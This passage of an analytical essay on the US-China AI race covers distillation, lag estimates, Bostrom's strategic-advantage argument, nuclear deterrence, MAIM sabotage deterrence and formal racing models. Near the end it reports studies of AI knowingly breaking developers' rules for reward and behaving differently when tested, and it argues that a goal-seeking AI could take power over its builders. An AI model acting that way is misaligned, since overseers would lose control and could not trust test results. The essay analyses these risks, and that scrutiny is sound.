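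Distillation does not need much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might come to 100 billion tokens. But a small model cannot learn everything a larger one can do. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (a measure of size) scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and badly elsewhere, and a developer still has to run its own training by trial and error to get strong reasoning. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its computing power, which is a large gain but not enough to offset a tenfold shortage.

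Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" to the strength of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

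American companies have since tried to stop distillation. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspicious customers through an industry body, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). By November, better safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, distillation mattered a good deal to Z.ai, though this doesn't show how much it helped Moonshot.

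Distillation is hard to stop even when some leading companies crack down on it. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Google's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). How much a follower can learn therefore depends on the least careful seller of a strong model. A leader can prevent this only if it keeps its best model off the market and no comparable model is for sale.

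### Stolen files and free downloads

A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model without needing to train it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about AI, but the stolen files concerned chips and data centres. In arguments about China, "theft" often means something else. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, presents the three companies' arrangement as a defence against industrial espionage, while Bloomberg describes its target as distillation, which is not illegal in itself.

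A leader can guard its model's weights much more closely than the answers it sells to millions of people, because it controls the computers that hold the weights. A follower that stole the weights would draw level on the day of the theft, but it would fall behind again unless it could improve the model as fast as the leader or steal the next one.

Followers can also catch up by using openly released models, which they don't have to steal or wait for. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run the model, change it and train it further. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which are themselves behind the leading developers, so open release mostly spreads what followers already have. For example, a country with no leading developer can download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and be about as far behind as Moonshot is.

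Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Developers can stop releasing their best models, and some have become less open. Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed, and Meta is less enthusiastic about open releases than it was. Baidu became more open after DeepSeek's success with R1. A leader that keeps its models closed can't stop a rival from releasing its own, and no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

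### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates from 2026 put followers three to ten months behind, and much of the spread comes from how people measure the gap. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. In October 2025, the best open models were on average 3 months, or 7 points, behind the best models of any kind. By May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that they were 4 months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models.

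Even these two figures agree only roughly. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly 7 months of progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains why such numbers vary. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score almost never equals an earlier leader's. An analyst has to compare it with the leading model that scored just above it, the one just below it, or a trend line, and each choice gives a different lag in months.

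The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a test whose questions they have seen, so the private results are probably more accurate. Results for particular skills fall in between. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software), and in September it found a lag of about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI security institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber.

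Chinese developers make most of the leading open models, so the gap between China and the United States looks similar. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on Epoch AI's index by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, and American companies made every model that set a new record. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind in April 2026.

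News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a difference of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI report. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) says Bloomberg's analysts measured 6 per cent in June, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent by October. The gap may really have narrowed, but these percentages are a poor guide to its size. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5 per cent higher than GPT-5, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

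A follower can nearly close the gap on general tests, and so rank high overall, while remaining far behind in a skill that matters to governments. The Chinese model Kimi K3 may be an example. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key tests. It came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. But Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the latest leading models in that area.

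The gaps among the leading American companies are much smaller. On Epoch AI's scores, first place changed hands at least six times between March 2025 and March 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it from OpenAI in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back about two weeks later. It moved between the two companies again in November and December, and again in February and March. Some of these changes are within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Pro by about a quarter of a point in December 2025, but the error range for each was about ten points wide, and an earlier edition of Epoch's index ranked them in the opposite order. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). None of the three companies had turned first place into a lasting lead in the models it sold.

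### When the same delay means a larger gap

A steady lag in time can mean a growing gap in capability, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. If the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a six-month lag, the leader is 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable when it doubles monthly.

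| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 15 days |

Each six months now contains more progress, so the gap grows even though the follower copies as well as before. In the RAND model, which measures the gap in logarithms, it rises from 0.35 to 4.2. The three months that a follower might need to train a model also become a serious handicap, because at monthly doubling they put the follower behind by a factor of eight. Better AI might also shorten the training, but only if the follower had enough chips.

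"Doubling" is hard to measure. It could mean twice as much research per day or twice as many tasks at the same cost, and test scores measure neither directly. But the same effect appears in test scores. On Epoch AI's index, models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models since reasoning models were introduced. A four-month lag is therefore a gap of 2 points at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one.

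### The case that AI will spread like electricity

Some economists and political scientists expect AI to change the world without giving anyone a permanent lead. As Sytsma describes this view, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that a country's rise depends less on inventing a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every industry, than on spreading it through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power, in part because it trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machine tools to use. If AI follows this pattern, a country that is months behind in research but better at adopting the results could become more powerful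 than the research leader.

Adoption has usually been slow. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric power took about four decades to raise productivity much in American factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which required new factories and new habits. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer ones.

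In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from the slow changes that people and organisations make to use those products. Hospitals, courts and power companies have good reasons to be cautious, and a better model does not remove those reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades.

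Slow adoption reduces the value of a lead, because the leader benefits only from what it can do with the technology before others have it. Suppose an economy needs ten years to reorganise itself around a new system and a rival copies the system in seven months. The leader will have completed about 6 per cent of the change when the rival starts. On these numbers, being first matters little compared with how well each country carries out the remaining 94 per cent.

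In later work, however, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that although the delay between rich and poor countries getting new technologies has shrunk, the difference in how intensively they use them has grown. A follower can have the technology and still fall behind in income, as happens in the RAND runs where the deployment gap outlasts the technology gap.

### Why this time could be different

Factories were slow to adopt electricity because their owners had to rebuild them around it. AI research may not have this problem, because the people who make AI are also its keenest users. As the previous section described, staff at the leading companies already write most of their code with it. If the important feedback comes from using AI to improve AI, slow adoption elsewhere would not protect followers, since a leader could move far ahead while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the product.

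Computing power is also harder to copy than an idea. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared three months later and did better than that forecast might suggest. But it is weak evidence that chips don't matter, because Moonshot relied on American chips in foreign data centres to develop it, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) from the German news site KIberblick.

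The American government has since moved to restrict that supply. Since 19 November 2026, supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States has required an export licence if the data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all foreign computing power. At the current rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, the leaders would then gain 14 points between Moonshot's major releases instead of 7. Z.ai may have to delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Smuggling and Chinese-made chips could still undo some of this, and Chinese-made chips become more likely to do so the longer the controls last.

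Anyone could buy an electric motor and take it apart. An AI developer can instead keep its strongest model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or sell the strong one a year later. That would block distillation and delay rivals in learning what is possible. The published gaps would also understate the leader's lead, since they compare only models that outsiders can test. But an unsold model brings in no revenue, which developers need to pay for chips. Two or three companies are also so close together that one that held back its best model might lose customers to the others. A leader could wait much longer if its lead were already large, so secrecy is more likely to extend a long lead than to create one.

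### Telling a fading lead from a compounding one

Sytsma advises governments to watch the feedbacks, including how quickly leaders deploy AI, how much they invest in hardware and how much wider use improves their models. These may change before the gap between leaders and followers does. But outsiders know little about how much wider use improves the models, so governments also need to measure the gap repeatedly.

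A lead is fading if the gap in capability shrinks from one measurement to the next. It is compounding if the gap grows by more each time, because a larger gap is then making the lead grow faster. A gap that grows by the same amount every year is more likely to come from a fixed advantage, such as a better supply of chips, and should stop growing when that advantage ends. Measuring the lead in months can hide these differences, because if AI research speeds up twofold, followers have to halve their lag in months to keep the capability gap the same. Epoch AI's readings of 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026 are too close together to show a trend.

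The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot will not show whether a lead compounds either, because the loss of chips and of distillation would be enough to explain late, weak models, even without self-reinforcing research on the American side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make a better comparison because they have similar resources, with large supplies of chips and strong models of their own. So far each has lost the lead soon after taking it. The clearest available sign that a lead had begun to compound would be if one of them kept it and its margin on private tests grew with every release while the others' spending kept pace. The tests would have to include models that the companies use only internally, because otherwise a leader could pull away without anyone outside noticing.

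## How a lead could become control over rivals, and how rivals might prevent it

A growing lead makes the leader richer and more capable, but to give other countries orders, the leader must also be able to overcome a rival that refuses. The best-known argument that AI could make this possible is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which applied the term "decisive strategic advantage" to AI.

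### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts with the length of the "takeoff", AI's transition from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, lasting hours or days, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second began its own. In a slow one, lasting decades, several projects would be under way at once and followers would have time to copy the leader. If the takeoff lasted months or years, either outcome would be possible.

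The lead a project needs therefore depends on the speed of the takeoff. Chinese developers lag American ones by about seven months on average. If a takeoff lasted three months, an American developer would finish four months before its Chinese rival started. If it lasted two years, the rival would start when the leader was less than a third of the way through. Either way, if both takeoffs ran at the same speed, the leader would be alone with superintelligence for seven months. It would have to gain control or stop its rival in that time. A faster takeoff would make both easier, because the rival would be weaker for most of those months.

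Bostrom gives several reasons why the leaders of a powerful state might choose not to dominate others even if they could. They may be content with what they have, doubt that a takeover would work, or be unwilling to accept the losses it would bring. People planning a takeover together also have to worry that the others will cut them out. A superintelligent AI with goals of its own would have fewer such reasons. It could be surer of success, it would need no human accomplices, and more resources would help it with almost any goal. So the argument that a leader would use its advantage is more convincing for an AI than for a government. A government might still act out of fear that its advantage could end when a rival caught up.

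### From capability to control

Writers have suggested that a leader with superintelligence could destroy its rivals' weapons, break into their computers, outproduce them, or manipulate their people and political leaders. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while it is losing, so nobody can safely invade it. To remove the threat of retaliation, a leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

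An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to find its rival's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and hit them all at about the same time. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys them all only 13 per cent of the time, and on average two survive. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each, at least one survives nearly one time in five. Fearon adds that nobody could test such a strike in advance, and that the rival could make it harder by using decoys or moving its missile submarines into large lakes, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

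A leader with a missile shield could still be attacked. Some missiles could evade the shield by changing course unpredictably, and a state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities beforehand, much as drugs are smuggled, and hide them there. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because of American work on such defences.

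Cyberattack may be more dangerous than either, because a single flaw in a command system could let an attacker disable every weapon at once. The chances above would then no longer be independent. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. The outage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

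Outproducing a nuclear-armed rival gives a country little control over it. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and an economy hundreds of times smaller, yet the United States has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. A poor but nuclear-armed follower might therefore keep control of its own territory despite a hundredfold income gap like that in the RAND simulations. It would still be weaker in disputes that matter less to it. Fearon compares such disputes to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one.

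Of the possible routes to control, Fearon has the weakest answer to political influence. Fearon expects propaganda to produce more distrust, and finds it fanciful that an AI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, though such an AI would be almost impossible to resist. But an AI might not need a majority if it could blackmail or manipulate a country's leaders or the officials who control its weapons, and Fearon admits to being unsure what anyone could do about that.

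Fearon's argument also applies only to the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and perhaps their close allies. A leader with much better drones and targeting might defeat any of the others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a colleague argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) that the leader's greatest advantage would be how fast it could invent and field new weapons of any kind. Countermeasures also take time, and a follower would have only months. But many of Fearon's countermeasures use existing technology, so a worried state could prepare them before its rival had superintelligence.

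This argument is hard to take further because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection, arguing that if we may imagine any ability at all, the only rational policy is to destroy all such AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. On this view, racing would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Nuclear forces are therefore a strong obstacle to the methods people can describe, but we don't know whether they would stop others.

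### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of Bostrom's argument began in July 1945, when the United States detonated the first atomic bomb. No other country had the bomb until the Soviet Union detonated one in August 1949. The American lead of 49 months was seven times as long as the average Chinese lag in AI.

During most of that time the United States had very few bombs. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, and in mid-1948 only about thirty of its aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western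 Europe.

The American atomic monopoly gave little political control either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing in 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that summer. The United States supplied the city by air. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government proposed international control without that threat, and the Soviet Union refused.

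Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, and other spies passed its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied it. As late as the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A leader can therefore badly overestimate how long its lead will last.

This history partly supports the sceptics, because even a monopoly on nuclear weapons gave America little control over a rival that could do serious harm in return. The Soviet army could then threaten only America's allies, whereas Russia and China can now destroy American cities.

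The comparison is weaker on speed. An atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one, while AI may help to build better AI. The American stockpile also kept growing after 1949 and passed 2,000 bombs by 1955. If the Soviet Union had needed ten years instead of four, it would have faced a far stronger monopolist, and Harmon's conclusions might not have held. The monopoly ended before the United States could turn it into overwhelming force, so it matters how much a leader in AI could build in a few months. We also can't infer from the monopoly's end what a different government would have done with the same advantage.

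### What a follower might do

The Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb, but a follower in AI that expects to be permanently subordinate may think it has no time to catch up. It could steal the leader's model, sabotage the leader's project, attack the data centres, or threaten to do one of these things unless the leader slows down. The leader could promise not to abuse its power, but such a promise would be hard to believe, as a later section explains.

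Suppose a follower is considering an attack to stop the leader's project. Let *q* be the chance that the project would otherwise bring lasting control, *a* the chance that the attack would prevent this, and *C* the harm to the follower from subordination. Let *w* be the chance that the attack starts a major war and *K* the harm from that war. The follower expects to gain from attacking if *qaC* is larger than *wK*.

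Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* and *a* are both one half and that *K* is 100. If second place means a loss of 4.4, as in the earlier example of a five-year loss, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 1.1 per cent. If the loss is permanent and equal to 20, the follower should accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. The prospect of permanent loss therefore makes an attack more tempting, but the follower should still attack only if it thinks war unlikely.

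Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes *q* small in their eyes. An attack might not stop the project, which makes *a* small, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes *w* large. But an intelligence explosion plainly under way would raise *q*, and the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

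Leaders could act on these numbers even if they were wrong. A country that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were about to become useless might attack, and Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, stresses this gap between real and perceived capabilities. States without strong AI projects may be especially dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

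### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning these threats into a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would disrupt the rival's project before it succeeded. It might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expected this response, none would have much reason to seek dominance through AI.

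The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the threat of nuclear revenge that discouraged both sides from attacking during the Cold War. TIME's opinion piece presenting the plan, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, notes that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to the stability of MAD. That shift took well over a decade, during which the Cuban missile crisis occurred. Unlike MAD, which relied on the threat of punishing an attack afterwards, MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

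States could begin sabotaging one another's AI projects without signing a treaty, since they already spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks. To make this safer, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain what would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate, and eventually to accept inspections of their data centres. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

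The comparison with MAD drew the most detailed criticism. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For instance, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research on AI without human involvement, is a clear enough threshold. But companies could approach this threshold gradually too, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when human researchers had stopped making a difference.

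Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but it helps less with AI research, because a fully automated laboratory might go unnoticed by rivals, unlike a national blackout.

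AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to follow each other's progress. Even if they could see it, they would have to act in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption that states can detect and stop some level of progress before it leads to superintelligence. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months to years. They add that poor visibility would make a race dangerous with or without MAIM, and that fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. This may be true, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work before the inspections began.

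Sabotage is probably easier now than it will be later. Large data centres give off so much heat that a state can't easily hide them underground, and many AI companies have weak security. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a developer could spread its training over many sites or rebuild what it lost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Security measures against ordinary thieves would also make sabotage harder, even if nobody intended that.

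Threats of attack may also lack credibility. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war, and the United States might therefore ignore its threats. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage. But even an anonymous attack could lead to escalation, especially if the victim guessed who was behind it.

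Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic difficulty. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage might not discourage a determined state. The larger the prize, the more reliable sabotage must be. Suppose that an attempt costs 1 unit and that sabotage takes away the prize but does no other harm. If the prize is worth 4.4, the attempt stops being worthwhile once sabotage has a 77 per cent chance of success. If the prize is permanent and worth 20, sabotage must succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. MAIM would therefore have to be most reliable in the case its supporters designed it for. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would at least slow the project, make it more expensive and reveal the rival's intentions. These are real benefits, though they amount to delay more than to deterrence.

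Rehman's co-authors on that critique, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, would rather make attacks unnecessary. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the AI industry be made more resilient, so that states have less reason to start a conflict over it. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. According to RAND research on resilience, those who lose the race to advanced AI might pull ahead later if they cope better with its risks. A follower that believed this would have much less reason to attack, but it would first have to believe that it could survive coming second.

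### The "suicide region"

A follower might also respond by releasing its own AI first, even if the AI is unsafe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this choice. Two countries are about to finish AGI, which is worth *V* if it is safe. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I* and the other receives a share *S* of the value. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research, and otherwise each country suffers a catastrophe costing *D*. The expected payoffs are:

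Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better than following if *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But deploying is better than having no AGI at all only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which depends on *D*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a country would deploy AGI to avoid coming second even though it expected to be worse off than with no AGI at all.

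Suppose that *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Leading beats following if *V* is above | Deploying beats having no AGI if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

If *V* is 30 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. A country certain that its rival will deploy therefore prefers to deploy first. A worse catastrophe widens the region without making either country more cautious. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

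The result depends on each country assuming its rival will deploy. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 6, so a country that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. This is the assurance game from the first section. Tan sets this outcome aside because the model describes a race already under way, where the rival's acceleration is the default. This assumption is reasonable if neither side can check or stop the other, because each would want to act just before its rival did. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could remove the pressure to race while the rival was far from finished, but expects a sprint near the end.

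The danger also cancels out only if both countries' AGI is equally safe. If a country thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm adds 10 units to the value of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". A country that thinks its own system is less safe has a reason to wait. With the percentages reversed, leading beats following only if *V* is above about 28.6 instead of 12.5. Under the model, a follower that has rushed its safety work therefore has some reason for restraint, if it admits the work is worse.

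Finally, the model assumes that the follower gets almost nothing because the leader dominates everyone. If nuclear forces survive, as Fearon expects, the follower gets more than that, and the pressure to go first is weaker. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the same reasoning that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone.

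### Three dangers of racing, and a leader without control

Whether a rival will accelerate by default depends partly on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They think talk of a race comes mostly from the United States and could push China into one. If they are right, a country that acts on the "suicide region" argument may help create the racing rival that the argument depends on.

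Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that starts such a race may lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. Some strategists hope that the United States could avoid losing by keeping a large lead, then use part of that lead to make AI safe and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. Success could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

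A war could start without a deliberate decision to prevent a rival's takeoff. AI capability is harder to count than missiles, so each side might believe it was stronger. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its forces. Faster weapons would leave less time to decide, and a weaker state might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating such decisions is a precedent. An arms race could therefore lead to war even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike would fail.

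Losing control of the AI would defeat the purpose of winning. A government that relied on superintelligence to dominate its rivals would have power over them only as long as the AI obeyed. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the AI pursued other goals, it might put itself at the top of the new hierarchy, above the country that built it. Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI to use a decisive advantage would then be reasons to expect it to use that advantage against the leader as well as the followers. Even the leader's allies might want to sabotage the project, because they would share the danger.

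Some evidence already suggests that developers' control over AI is imperfect. Rendall and colleagues cite several investigations from 2026 as evidence that AI can knowingly break its developers' rules to obtain a reward. One of these investigations looked into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's systems and the AI company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A government could therefore test its AI thoroughly, believe that it had control, and discover its mistake only when it tried to use the AI against a rival.

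## How the stakes of winning lower safety precautions

Tan's model is about whether to deploy AGI that might be unsafe, but developers also decide how safe to make it. Testing and security take time and computing power, so a developer that expects to lose a great deal by coming second has a reason to do less of both. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have extended and partly corrected their model.

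### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

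Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.2, for a score of 0.4. The weaker team then launches its AI with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. Teams can gain more by skipping precautions when µ, the range of their capabilities, is small. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score, which nearly always changes the winner if capabilities differ by a tenth of a point and seldom does if they range from 0 to 10.

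The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it gains *es* whenever the cut changes the result. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

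*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ is at least *en*.

Adding teams to the race lowers safety. Each team gains as much as before from skimping on precautions, but it wins less often, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting corners mostly endangers a victory it already expects. A weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker, so it has little to lose. The same balancing gives *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is how fast safety rises with capability. The solution is

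*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The strongest team still wins, because every team follows the same rule. A disaster is most likely when all the teams happen to be weak.

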